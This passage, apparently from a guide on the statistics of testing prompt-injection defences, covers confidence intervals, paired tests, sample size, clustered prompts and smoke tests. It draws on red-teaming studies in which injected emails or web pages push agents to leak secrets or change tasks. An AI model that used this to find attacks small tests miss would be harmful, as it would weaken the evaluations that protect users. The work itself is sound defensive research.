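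The 3.9% is lower than the 4.8% in the Clopper–Pearson interval because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the top, since the true rate can't be below a measured rate of zero. Either is acceptable if evaluators state which they used. *Learning to Inject* (2026), a paper on automated attacks, uses two-sided Wilson intervals. Two of its standard attacks never succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 144 AgentDojo cases, for which it gives an upper limit of 2.6%. The one-sided bound would be 2.1%.

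A count of zero successful attacks can also be misleading if some runs crashed. A tester who records three crashed runs as blocked attacks could report 0 successes in 75 runs, although nobody knows whether those three attacks would have succeeded. *PACE* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, reports technical failures as a separate rate and removes a result from its main table if more than 5% of the runs failed this way.

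### Detectors that raise no false alarms

The same bound applies to false positives, where it can have larger consequences. If a detector flags none of 50 clean documents, its false positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%. Suppose a company installs this detector on a mail system that handles 10,000 emails a day, ten of which contain injections, and the detector catches all ten.

| True false positive rate | Chance of no false alarm in 50 documents | False alarms per day | Share of flagged emails with an injection |
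|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 10 | 50% |
| 1% | 61% | 100 | 9% |
| 5.8% | 5% | 579 | 1.7% |

The test on 50 documents can't reliably distinguish these detectors, though staff would soon notice the difference between ten false alarms a day and 579. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.1%, the company would need to test about 3,000 clean documents without a false alarm. Clean documents are much easier to collect than realistic attacks, so evaluators can measure a detector's false positive rate on more than a few dozen cases.

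*PIDS-Bench* (2026) shows how precise a result from a larger set can be. One of its detectors wrongly flagged 31.4% of deliberately difficult harmless inputs, with an interval of 28.8% to 34.2%. An interval that narrow corresponds to about 1,100 independent inputs. The detector therefore almost certainly missed the benchmark's target of 10%, at least on inputs this difficult.

### Comparing two defences on the same cases

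Developers who want to know which of two defences is better should compare them case by case if both faced the same attacks. Some attacks are harder to stop than others, and comparing within cases removes that source of variation. By Miller's formula, this pairing halves the variance of the difference when the two models' scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5.

For results that are either success or failure, the standard method is McNemar's test. Suppose defences A and B each face the same 75 attacks:

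| | Attack succeeds against B | Attack fails against B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack succeeds against A | 4 | 8 |
| Attack fails against A | 1 | 62 |

The ASR is 16% for A (12 of 75) and 6.7% for B (5 of 75). Both defences had the same result in 66 cases, and these don't help to decide which is better. The test therefore uses only the nine cases where the results differ, eight of which favour B. If the defences were equally good, each of the nine would be equally likely to favour either one. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1, in either direction, would then be 2 × (1 + 9) ÷ 2⁹ = 3.9%. This is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if the p-value is below 5%.

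This result could not have been calculated from the two ASRs alone. A test that treats them as coming from separate sets of 75 attacks gives a p-value of 7%. If the same totals had come from 12 attacks that succeeded only against A and five that succeeded only against B, McNemar's test would have given 14%. Readers of papers that publish only the totals therefore cannot make the best comparison.

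Checking whether two confidence intervals overlap is a poor substitute for testing the paired difference. The Wilson intervals here, 9–26% for A and 3–15% for B, overlap even though the paired difference is significant. *MemForm* notes that intervals for several lightweight defences overlap substantially with those for no defence, and treats this as limited evidence of improvement. That caution is reasonable, but an interval for the paired difference would measure the improvement directly. *Beyond Instruction Override* provides such intervals for each defence against no defence.

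McNemar's test can't reach significance at the 5% level when two defences differ on fewer than six cases. If five cases differ and all favour the same defence, the p-value is 6.3%, and with six it is 3.1%. Two defences with ASRs of 0% and 4% on the same 75 attacks differ on only three cases, so the p-value is 25%.

The 40 rewritten attacks in *The Devil is in the Context* give a borderline result. Seven succeeded without a defence and one succeeded against CaMeL. If that one was among the seven, the outcomes differ on six attacks, all in CaMeL's favour, and the p-value is 3.1%. If it was a different attack, the outcomes differ on eight, seven of them in CaMeL's favour, and the p-value is 7.0%.

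### How many cases a comparison needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect a difference of a given size. Researchers often aim for 80%. If two defences have true ASRs of p₁ and p₂ and each faces its own set of n independent cases, the number needed per defence is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For true rates of 10% and 5%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430.

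| True ASRs | Cases needed per defence |
|---|---|
| 40% and 10% | 30 |
| 20% and 10% | 200 |
| 10% and 5% | 430 |
| 5% and 2.5% | 900 |
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 |

A few dozen cases are enough to show that a defence reduces successful attacks, since attack success rates without a defence are often 40% or more. They are far too few to rank good defences, and showing further progress takes more cases as defences improve.

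Testing two defences on the same cases can reduce the number of cases needed to tell them apart, depending on how much their failures overlap. Distinguishing a 10% failure rate from a 5% one takes about 155 shared cases if every attack that beats the better defence also beats the worse one. If the failures are unrelated, it takes about 440, which is no fewer than testing each defence on separate cases would require for each.

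Small tests also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 75 separate cases per defence and true rates of 10% and 5%, the power is only about 21%. The true gap is five percentage points, but the measured gap must be at least about eight to be significant. A tester who publishes only significant results will therefore report gaps that are too large.

A very large test has the opposite problem, because even an unimportant difference can be statistically significant. *Evaluating Prompt Injection Defenses for Educational LLM Tutors* (2026) reports a p-value below 10⁻²⁵ for the improvement from a one-layer defence to a multilayer one. That rules out chance on the paper's synthetic prompts, but it doesn't measure the size of the improvement or show that it would hold with real students. The paper lists testing with real students as future work.

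### Many comparisons at once

At a 5% significance level, about one in 20 comparisons between equally good defences will look significant by chance. Nine defences form 36 pairs. If all nine were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be 84% (1 − 0.95³⁶). The comparisons aren't fully independent because they share defences, but the risk is still high.

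Holm's correction controls this risk. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 36 comparisons, the smallest has to be below 5% ÷ 36, the next below 5% ÷ 35, and so on, and the tester stops at the first one that fails. The simpler Bonferroni correction requires every p-value to be below 5% ÷ 36, so it misses more real differences.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a software library for such analyses, shows the effect on a published ranking of nine language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on MMLU, a general knowledge test with 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. These gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points, each with a corrected p-value of 6.5%. Without the correction, an ordinary test of two proportions gives p-values between about 2%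 and 3% for all three, so a reader checking one pair at a time would have judged them significant.

Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. A paired analysis would probably find fewer uncertain gaps. Even so, if a one-point gap is uncertain with 14,000 questions, the gaps between defences tested on 75 instructions must be much larger to support a ranking.

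Holm's correction doesn't always change which results are significant. *Learning to Inject* uses McNemar's test to compare its automated attack with the strongest fixed one on four models. Three of the p-values are below 0.01% and the fourth is 3.1%. Under Holm's correction, the largest of the four only has to be below 5%, so all four remain significant. The fourth would not have been significant under Bonferroni's limit of 1.25%.

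Having few cases and many comparisons can make statistical significance unattainable. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies a related problem, recorded 2,705 runs but on a small set of tasks. It treated each task as one observation, and its smallest corrected p-value was 12.5%. The paper emphasises effect sizes instead, which is sensible as long as readers remember that chance could explain the effects.

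### Small samples in published safety tests

The wider literature on model safety has the same problem. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) examines jailbreak tests. The common datasets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, but researchers often run only some of them, in some papers as few as 40 or 50. Even if an attack is run on 150 prompts and succeeds on 75, the 95% confidence interval for its success rate is 41.7% to 58.3%.

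Beyer and colleagues re-examined a claim by Guan and colleagues (2024) that OpenAI's o1 model was better than earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. On 250 harmless prompts that sound harmful, o1 answered 232 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 222, a difference with a p-value of about 12%. The public data alone therefore didn't support the claim about harmless requests, although Beyer and colleagues consider the paper's conclusions sound because it also used larger internal datasets. Because they had only counts estimated from a chart, they had to use an unpaired test. McNemar's test, which needs the results for each prompt, might have been more sensitive.

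A confidence interval does not account for systematic errors in how replies are judged. On 313 harmful prompts, an automated judge credited o1 with 274 correct refusals (88%) and Claude with 247 (79%), a difference with a p-value of 0.4%. When people judged the replies, the rates were 92% for o1 and 90% for Claude, and the p-value was 38%. The automated judge had underestimated Claude more than o1, and using it on more prompts would have made the wrong conclusion look more certain.

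Arawjo's remedy for such errors is prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the replies, and the difference between their verdicts and the judge's is used to correct the judge's score on the full set. The resulting interval is wider because it includes the uncertainty of the correction. The correction is needed even when the judge and people agree closely. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of false findings was highest when agreement on numerical scores was high, and for yes-or-no verdicts the risk shrank but never disappeared.

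Beyer and colleagues also give the case for small datasets. Strong automated attacks can take hundreds of thousands of model queries per prompt, so larger sets would exclude many university groups, and 50 prompts are enough to show that an attack works if it nearly always succeeds. The power calculation supports this last claim, since few cases are enough to detect a large effect, but it doesn't support using the same 50 prompts to rank two defences that both block most attacks.

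Many papers give no measure of uncertainty. Arawjo cites a count of over 400 papers on AI benchmarks in general, of which only 16% reported any statistics. Practice in injection research may differ. According to NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, common ways of analysing benchmark results can fail to quantify uncertainty accurately. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that NIST's draft guidance on benchmark tests recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

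Some recent injection papers already report confidence intervals. *SecPO* (2026) and *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), both about training models to resist injections, give Clopper–Pearson intervals for their main results. *PACE* gives a Wilson interval for one result but none in its main tables, and accordingly does not claim that the differences in those tables are significant.

*Meta-SecAlign* calculates its intervals by multiplying each published percentage by the number of cases and rounding to a whole number of successes. Readers can do the same for any paper that states its number of cases. For instance, the tool filter and detector tested on 40 of a company's own emails might have attack success rates of 2.5% and 17.5%, which correspond to one and seven successes, with Wilson intervals of 0.4–13% and 9–32%.

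## When many prompts share a few instructions

The intervals in the previous section assume independent cases. BIPIA's email test has 11,250 prompts, but they come from only 75 instructions, each placed in 50 emails at three positions. If the prompts were independent, a defence with an ASR of 10% on this test would have a 95% confidence interval of 10% ± 0.6 percentage points. But an instruction that works in one email is likely to work in others, so its 150 prompts tend to succeed or fail together.

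In the extreme case, each instruction works in all of its 150 prompts or in none. A tester could then get the same ASR by running one prompt per instruction, so the test would have only 75 independent observations. Its interval would be ±6.8 points, twelve times as wide as if all 11,250 prompts were independent.

### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

Real tests fall somewhere between these extremes. Prompts that share an instruction form a cluster, and the intraclass correlation (ρ, the Greek letter rho) measures how alike the results within a cluster are. For yes-or-no results with an overall rate p, it is the share of the variance that comes from differences between clusters:

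ρ = variance of the instructions' true success rates ÷ p(1 − p)

If every instruction has a true ASR of 10%, ρ is 0. If a tenth of the instructions always work and the rest never do, ρ is 1. Suppose instead that 20 of the 75 instructions each work in 37.5% of prompts and the other 55 never work. The overall ASR is still 10%, and the variance between instructions is 0.0275. Dividing that variance by 0.09 gives a ρ of about 0.3.

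The effect on precision follows from the variance of a cluster's average. Adding up m results gives m variances and m(m − 1) covariances between pairs, each ρ times as large as a variance. The variance of the average is therefore

(p(1 − p) ÷ m) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The first factor is the variance m independent results would give. The second is the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies that variance. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. With 150 prompts per instruction and an assumed ρ of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 149 × 0.3 = 45.7, so the 11,250 prompts give about the same precision as 246 independent ones.

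| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Interval around an ASR of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11,250 | ±0.6 points |
| 0.05 | 8.5 | 1,331 | ±1.6 points |
| 0.1 | 15.9 | 708 | ±2.2 points |
| 0.3 | 45.7 | 246 | ±3.7 points |
| 1 | 150 | 75 | ±6.8 points |

Even a correlation of 0.05, which looks negligible, nearly triples the width of the interval because the formula multiplies it by 149.

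Adding more prompts per instruction soon adds little information. At a ρ of 0.3, the effective sample size can never exceed 75 ÷ 0.3 = 250, however many emails the tester adds. Ten prompts per instruction, or 750 in total, are equivalent to 203 independent cases. The remaining 10,500 prompts raise that figure only to 246.

### Emails are shared too

The design effect treats results for different instructions as independent, but all 75 instructions appear in the same 50 emails. Some emails may be easier to attack than others. To allow for this, a tester can split the variance of a single result into a part due to the instruction, a part due to the email and a remainder:

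variance of the ASR = instruction variance ÷ 75 + email variance ÷ 50 + remainder ÷ 11,250

Each divisor is the number of separate draws for that part of the variance. Suppose the instruction accounts for 30% of the total variance of 0.09, the email for 10% and the remainder for 60%. The three terms are then 0.00036, 0.00018 and 0.000005, which gives an interval of ±4.6 points. Doubling the number of positions would leave the interval at ±4.6, while doubling the emails would reduce it to ±4.2 and doubling the instructions to ±3.7.

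The formula is a simplification, because an instruction that works only in certain emails will probably work in them at all three positions. The right divisor for that part of the remainder is the number of instruction-email pairs, 3,750. Dividing the whole remainder by 3,750 would still leave the interval at ±4.6 points.

Which number of cases limits the precision depends on what the tester wants to claim.

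| Claim about | What limits it | Interval in this example |
|---|---|---|
| These 11,250 prompts | Randomness in the replies and errors by the judge | No sampling of cases involved |
| The same instructions in new emails | 50 emails | ±2.7 points |
| New instructions in the same emails | 75 instructions | ±3.7 points |
| New instructions in new emails | Both | ±4.6 points |
| New types of attack in new emails | 15 attack types | Up to ±8.7 points |
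| Other user tasks | One task | Impossible to calculate |

The figure for new types of attack assumes that instructions of the same type are equally effective, so that all the instruction variance lies between BIPIA's 15 types. The last row has no interval because a single task gives no information about how much tasks differ.

The distinction matters most when no attack succeeds. If all 11,250 prompts were independent, the one-sided upper bound on the true ASR would be 0.03%. But the prompts contain only 75 different instructions, and the bound for 0 successes out of 75 is 3.9%. The ASR for new instructions in these emails can't exceed the share of such instructions that succeed at least once, so 3.9% is a safe limit, though often a pessimistic one.

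Other calculations of how much a clean result proves also depend on the prompts being independent. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares harm rates of 1% and 0.5% in tests for harmful output. A clean result on 458 prompts shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of ten. AdvBench, a public list of 520 harmful requests, is large enough only if its prompts are approximately independent, as Kaur's theorem requires. A design effect of 1.14 would bring its effective size below 458.

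### Clustered standard errors

Testers seldom know ρ in advance. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which estimate the effect of clustering from the results themselves. For the email test, the calculation has four steps:

1. Score each prompt 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed, and subtract the overall ASR from every score.
2. Add up the differences within each instruction's 150 prompts.
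3. Square the 75 totals and add the squares together.
4. Take the square root and divide it by 11,250.

If the results within a cluster are unrelated, the positive and negative differences in step 2 mostly cancel. If the results are alike, the differences add up to large totals, and squaring gives those totals more weight. When all clusters are the same size, the resulting standard error is almost the same as the ordinary one computed from the 75 instructions' separate ASRs.

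Miller applied the method to Anthropic models on three tests unrelated to prompt injection. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, while MGSM asks the same maths questions in several languages.

| Test | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

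The ordinary standard error was too small by a factor of three on DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, but nearly right on RACE-H, which has about three. The MGSM figures imply a ρ of about 0.28 and an effective sample size of roughly 700.

Comparisons between defences need the same correction. Suppose defences A and B give identical results on 74 of 75 instructions, but the remaining one always works against A and never against B. The defences differ on 150 prompts, all in B's favour. McNemar's test, which assumes independent cases, would give a p-value below 10⁻⁴⁰. Miller's clustered formula for paired differences gives a difference of 1.3 points with a standard error of 1.3, and a p-value of about 31%. The clustered result is much more sensible because all the evidence for B comes from one instruction.

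Miller's formula handles only one kind of cluster at a time. To account for both instructions and emails, a tester can calculate the variance clustered by each and add the two results. Both include the remainder, so the tester then subtracts it once.

The method also needs enough clusters to estimate how much they differ. With only a few, it tends to underestimate the uncertainty. If no attack succeeds, it gives a standard error of zero, as the ordinary formula does.

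### One hundred maths problems from ten templates

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how much clustering reduces precision and checked whether testers can predict the loss. The experiments used maths and coding benchmarks, so they test the statistical methods but do not show how strongly injection results cluster.

The first benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, consists of templates that each produce many variants of one school maths problem. Qiu generated 64 answers to each problem with a small maths model, then simulated evaluations of 100 problems by drawing from this pool 1,000 times. The evaluations all had the same mix of difficulty but used different numbers of templates.

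| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score | Ordinary 95% intervals that contain the true score | Intervals from resampling whole templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 points | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 points | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 points | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 points | 51% | 85% |

The score varied about three and a half times as much with ten templates as with 100, but the ordinary interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every design. With ten templates, it therefore missed the true score almost half the time. Resampling whole templates, a method closely related to clustered standard errors, improved coverage a great deal, but with ten templates the intervals still contained the true score only 85% of the time.

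Qiu then tried to use a pilot to predict the loss of precision, estimating ρ from 15 of the original maths questions and checking the prediction on the other 85. The median estimate of ρ was 0.74. With ten variants per template, this gives a design effect of 1 + 9 × 0.74 = 7.66 and a predicted standard deviation √7.66 = 2.77 times as large as with one variant per template. The measured ratio was 3.52.

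Most of the gap came from the comparison design with 100 templates, which drew a large share of the pool (40 of 85 templates for the easiest level, for example). When a sample contains nearly half of a pool, its average is close to the pool's average, so the scores varied less than the textbook formula predicts. Once Qiu included this effect, the predicted ratio was 3.49. The correction applies when the tester wants to estimate the score on a fixed pool, but not when the tester wants to generalise from BIPIA's 75 instructions to all instructions of the same kind, because that population has no fixed size.

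The simple factor of 2.77 was the right one for widening the confidence interval. It raises the ordinary standard error from about 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the measured 9.2. In the designs with shared templates, intervals widened this way contained the true score 93% to 98% of the time.

In individual trials, the method's predicted ratio was off by as much as 16%, and pilots with only six questions produced errors from −38% to +20%. The correction also failed for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts is right. For that score, the widened intervals contained the true value only 85% of the time with 20 templates and 76% with ten. The correction may therefore also fail for injection studies that count success within several attempts.

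### Programming tasks and leaking sources

The second benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 real programming tasks from 12 software projects. Qiu used published results for 129 AI systems, estimated the variation from ten of the systems, and predicted the precision of simulated 40-task evaluations of the other 119.

Tasks from the same project were far less alike than variants of a maths template, with a median ρ of 0.034. Drawing 20 tasks from each of two projects still raised the standard deviation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave about as much precision as 26 chosen at random. The predictions were within 3% of the median measured ratio for evaluations with two, four or eight projects. Predictions based on results from only three earlier systems were nearly as good as those based on ten.

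Evaluations with very few projects show how badly the method of resampling clusters can fail.

| Projects × tasks | Intervals from resampling whole projects that contain the true score |
|---|---|
| 8 × 5 | 91% |
| 4 × 10 | 82% |
| 2 × 20 | 53% |
| 1 × 40 | 0% |

With one project, every resample contains the same 40 tasks, so the interval has zero width. The ordinary interval, widened using ρ from earlier systems, contained the true value 94% to 95% of the time. A test with few clusters therefore needs outside information on how much clusters differ.

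ρ varied between systems, with most values between 0.007 and 0.073, so an estimate from one system may not suit another. Much of the similarity within projects came from how difficult their tasks were. When Qiu adjusted for how often other systems solved each task, the median ρ fell to 0.012.

A test on a third benchmark, MATH-500, shows that a large ρ does not prove that cases share a source. Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and drew whole groups. The formula predicted the extra variation reasonably well (a ratio of 3.14, against a measured 2.87), but the problems in a group have no common template. The scores varied because the mix of subjects and difficulty changed from draw to draw. When Qiu kept the mix fixed, ordinary intervals had 99% coverage. In an injection test, a changing mix of fraud and advertising attacks could have the same effect, and keeping the mix fixed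 would remove that part of the variation without any new instructions.

Qiu also reports a mistake in the first version of the analysis. GSM-Symbolic has three difficulty levels, and templates at different levels come from the same 100 original questions. Qiu divided the templates between pilot and test separately at each level, so no template was on both sides, but between 28 and 37 of the roughly 35 original questions in each pilot also appeared on the test side through another level. Correcting the division left the main results unchanged but lowered coverage for the 16-attempt score from 87% and 80% to 85% and 76%. Part of that drop may have come from the corrected pilot having fewer questions. The same mistake would be easy to make in an injection test that includes several rewrites of each instruction.

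### Wordings, scenarios and repeated runs

Results can cluster at several levels, and a confidence interval may account for only one of them. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested whether web pages could make an agent send out a made-up secret. They state that an ASR varies with the wording of the attack, between whole runs, and by chance in individual trials. A Wilson interval accounts for only the last of these.

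Wording made the largest difference. Rahman and Kim wrote five versions of one attack and ran each ten times against GPT-4o. Success rates for the five versions ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. Treating the 50 trials as independent gives a Wilson interval of 39% to 65%. But if the five wordings are the observations, the standard error is about 20 points (45 ÷ √5), and the experiment provides very little information about the average over other wordings. Rahman and Kim therefore call their pooled rates descriptive.

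A scenario is the situation around the attack, including the user's task, the attacker's role and the document that carries the injection. *Beyond Instruction Override*, Amazon's benchmark of attacks that tamper with the user's task, has 90 scenarios, called cases. Without a defence, the average ASR was 12.7% in marketplace disputes, 14.8% in office work and 23.4% in software projects. Results also varied within a case. For one case, a dispute over a camera, the paper prints one attack for each of five lines of argument. Two of these attacks failed on all five models tested, and the other three worked on one, two and three models.

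Results also vary between repeated runs. Rahman and Kim ran the same set-up twice, each time with eight wordings and 20 trials per wording. The attack succeeded in 51 of 160 trials (31.9%) in one run and 64 of 160 (40.0%) in the other, a gap of about eight percentage points. They describe this as a swing of about 13 points, but 13 is the difference in the number of successes.

That gap is still larger than chance in the trials would usually produce. Most of the eight wordings worked nearly always or almost never, so their results would vary little by chance. If each wording's success rate had stayed the same, the gap between two runs would typically be about three points. Something may have changed between the runs, such as the model behind OpenAI's service, but the paper does not identify a cause.

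Setting the model's temperature to zero, which is meant to make it choose the most likely word each time, does not reliably remove this variation. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at temperature zero. The share of exact matches was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make scores more stable. Suppose the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across cases. At temperature zero, cases above 50% might always succeed and those below might always fail. The variance between cases would triple, from 1/12 to 1/4. The score from one run would be no more precise than before, and averaging several runs would no longer help.

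The judge adds another source of variation if it gives different verdicts on the same reply. Monteuuis and colleagues studied jailbreaks and had a model judge each reply up to ten times. Counting an attack as successful only if all ten verdicts agreed lowered the ASR by 12 to 24 points. The extra verdicts changed nothing when the judge's temperature was set to zero.

### Counting runs or resampling cases

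Testers who run each prompt several times have to decide what counts as an observation. Monteuuis and colleagues run 1,000 prompts with five random seeds each and calculate Wilson intervals with n set to 5,000. At an ASR of 50%, that gives an interval of ±1.4 points. If the five runs of a prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be 1,000 and the interval ±3.1 points. The right width lies between the two and depends on how often the runs agree. Miller warns against pooling repeated answers this way and recommends averaging them for each question first.

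The effective sample size may be much smaller. The same paper attributes large differences between seeds partly to an evaluation set of ten prompts. If repeated runs of each prompt always agreed, the effective sample size would be ten, and the 95% Wilson interval for an observed rate of 50% would run from 24% to 76%.

*Beyond Instruction Override* avoids this problem by resampling whole cases. Each case has about 16 attacks with the same harmful goal, and five models faced all of them, for a total of 7,165 attacked runs per defence. The calculation works as follows:

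1. List the 90 cases, keeping all of a case's attacks and results together.
2. Draw a case at random, put it back and repeat until there are 90. A typical draw contains about 57 different cases, some of them more than once.
3. Include every attack of each drawn case. A case drawn twice counts twice.
4. Calculate the ASR for each model, then take the plain average of the five.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are 10,000 averages.
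6. Sort the averages and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is the 95% interval.

The method uses the same 10,000 draws for every defence, so it also gives an interval for the difference between two defences. The table compares the published intervals with those calculated from the same results as if all 7,165 runs were independent. Progent restricts the agent's tool calls with automatically written rules, and DRIFT's filter removes suspected injections from what tools return.

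| Defence | ASR | Interval if runs were independent | Interval from resampling cases | Change from no defence, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.0% | 16.2–17.9% | 13.3–21.1% | |
| Markers around outside text | 15.6% | 14.8–16.4% | 12.0–19.4% | −1.4 (−2.3 to −0.6) |
| Progent | 15.4% | 14.6–16.3% | 11.5–19.6% | −1.6 (−4.0 to +0.6) |
| DRIFT's filter | 6.6% | 6.0–7.2% | 4.8–8.5% | −10.4 (−13.3 to −7.8) |

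Without a defence, the interval from resampling cases is more than four times as wide as the other one. The two smallest improvements show why testers should also resample the differences. Progent lowered the ASR by slightly more than the markers did, but only the markers' improvement is distinguishable from zero, probably because the markers had a similar small effect in most cases while Progent's effect varied more from case to case.

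These intervals account for ordinary randomness in individual runs, because it contributes to the differences between cases, but not for a change that affects a whole run at once, such as a model update between the tests of two defences. They also don't cover new models or workplaces, because every draw keeps the same five models and three simulated workplaces. For defences with an ASR near zero, the bootstrap has the weakness described in the previous section.

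Resampling individual results can produce confidence intervals that are much too narrow when prompts share instructions. Biswas calculated intervals for detectors by resampling individual attacks from the test set 1,000 times. These intervals are too narrow if several of the attacks contain the same or closely related instructions.

### How strongly attack results cluster

The assumed ρ of 0.3 for the email test needs evidence, but published measurements of ρ for injection tests are hard to find. The intervals from *Beyond Instruction Override* allow a rough estimate. Without a defence, they imply a design effect of about 20. Each case has about 80 results, so ρ is about 0.24, and the 7,165 runs provide about as much information as 360 independent runs. With DRIFT's filter, the design effect falls to about 10 and ρ to 0.12, so a value measured without a defence may not apply to a defended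 system.

This cluster also differs in kind from BIPIA's, because it contains different attacks in the same scenario, while a BIPIA cluster contains one instruction in many emails. Rahman and Kim's eight wordings give a ρ of about 0.7 for GPT-4o, but each of their clusters is 20 trials of an identical page, and they chose the wordings by hand.

Two studies of jailbreaks report how much success varies between prompts. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) gives a variance that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, and *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) gives figures for two experiments that correspond to 0.15 and 0.11. Both studies modelled log-odds, and correlations on that scale are usually higher than ρ for the yes-or-no results, especially when few attacks succeed.

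| Results that share | Benchmark or study | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|
| A software project | SWE-bench Verified | 0.03 |
| A scenario, with DRIFT's filter | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 0.12 |
| A scenario, with no defence | *Beyond Instruction Override* | 0.24 |
| A maths question in several languages | MGSM | 0.28 |
| An identical attack page | Rahman and Kim | 0.7 |
| A maths template | GSM-Symbolic | 0.74 |

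A value of 0.3 for BIPIA's instructions is therefore plausible but unproven. At the lowest value in the table, the 11,250 email prompts would be equivalent to about 1,850 independent cases, with an interval of ±1.4 points around an ASR of 10%. At the highest, they would be equivalent to about 100, with an interval of ±5.9 points. Anyone with stored BIPIA results could narrow this range by calculating the ASR for each of the 75 instructions.

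## Small smoke tests compared with full evaluations

Testers can often leave out most of the prompts that share an instruction, because the extra prompts add so little information. Leaving them out also saves time. The automated attack in *Learning to Inject* tries up to 260 versions of an injection per test case, which takes about an hour and a half on one graphics card, so running it on all 949 cases of AgentDojo, a suite of simulated agent tasks, could take 59 days. Many testers run only part of a benchmark. Some use this as a smoke test, a short run meant to reveal gross failures before the full evaluation. Others use it in place of the full evaluation, which is much riskier.

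### Faults that a few cases reveal

A smoke test works well for faults that affect most or all cases.

| Fault | Quick check |
|---|---|
| Injections never reach the agent | Look for the injected text in the records of a few attacked runs |
| The judge never records a success | Run attacks known to work on the undefended model |
| The judge records a success every time | Run the same tasks without an injection |
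| The defence blocks everything | Run ten ordinary tasks with the defence on |
| The defence halts the agent whenever an attack is present | Count the user tasks completed in attacked runs |

These checks need very few cases. In the benchmark that Shaw audited, 39 of 43 injections never reached the agent. Reading the records for three randomly chosen injections would have given a better than 99.9% chance of finding at least one missing. If an agent normally completes 80% of its tasks, the chance that it fails ten in a row is about one in ten million (0.2¹⁰), so ten straight failures with the defence on are almost certainly caused by the defence.

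Checking the judge requires attacks that often succeed against the undefended model. If half of them succeed, a working judge has about a one-in-a-million chance of recording no successes in 20 cases. If only 10% succeed, that chance rises to 12%, and the tester could mistake a working judge for a broken one.

The last check in the table is easy to forget. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested the small open model Qwen3-4B with and without the detector PromptGuard. On AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, the agent completed 62 of 97 with the detector and 60 without it, so a test on clean tasks would have shown no problem. Under one type of attack, however, it completed 16% of user tasks with the detector, compared with 32% without it.

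Faults that affect only some cases are harder to find. For example, AgentDojo's standard attack addresses the model by name, and using the wrong model's name roughly halves the ASR. In a 20-case test, the attack would then succeed about five times instead of about nine, a difference that could easily arise by chance.

### What 20 cases miss

Suppose a defence fails on 5% of cases. The chance that 20 random cases include none of them is 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

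| Share of cases where the defence fails | Chance that 20 random cases miss the failure | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2% | 14 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

A failure can be rare in the benchmark and still be serious. Each of AgentDojo's Slack injection tasks (the attackers' goals) appears in 21 of the 949 cases. If a defence always failed against one of these tasks and never against anything else, an attacker with that goal would succeed every time, yet 64% of random 20-case tests would include none of the 21 cases.

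Short tests are even less reliable for choosing between defences. Suppose a developer tries ten defences, each with a true ASR of 10%, on 20 attacks each. Each defence has a 12% chance of blocking all 20. If the results are independent, there is a 73% chance that at least one will do so (1 − 0.878¹⁰). The developer would probably pick that one, although it is no better than the rest and would let through about two of the next 20 attacks.

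A 20-attack smoke test might not identify a better defence among the ten. If one had a true ASR of 5% and the other nine had 10%, the better one would block all 20 attacks in 36% of tests. But each time all ten were tested, the other nine would together produce an average of about 1.1 perfect scores, so about three quarters of all perfect scores would belong to worse defences.

Longer tests reduce this problem but don't remove it. In a 95-case test, a defence with a true ASR of 10% would almost never score zero, but the lowest score among ten such defences would still typically be about 5%. Evaluators therefore need to check the lowest-scoring defence on new cases, even after a long first test.

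### How well a random subset predicts the full score

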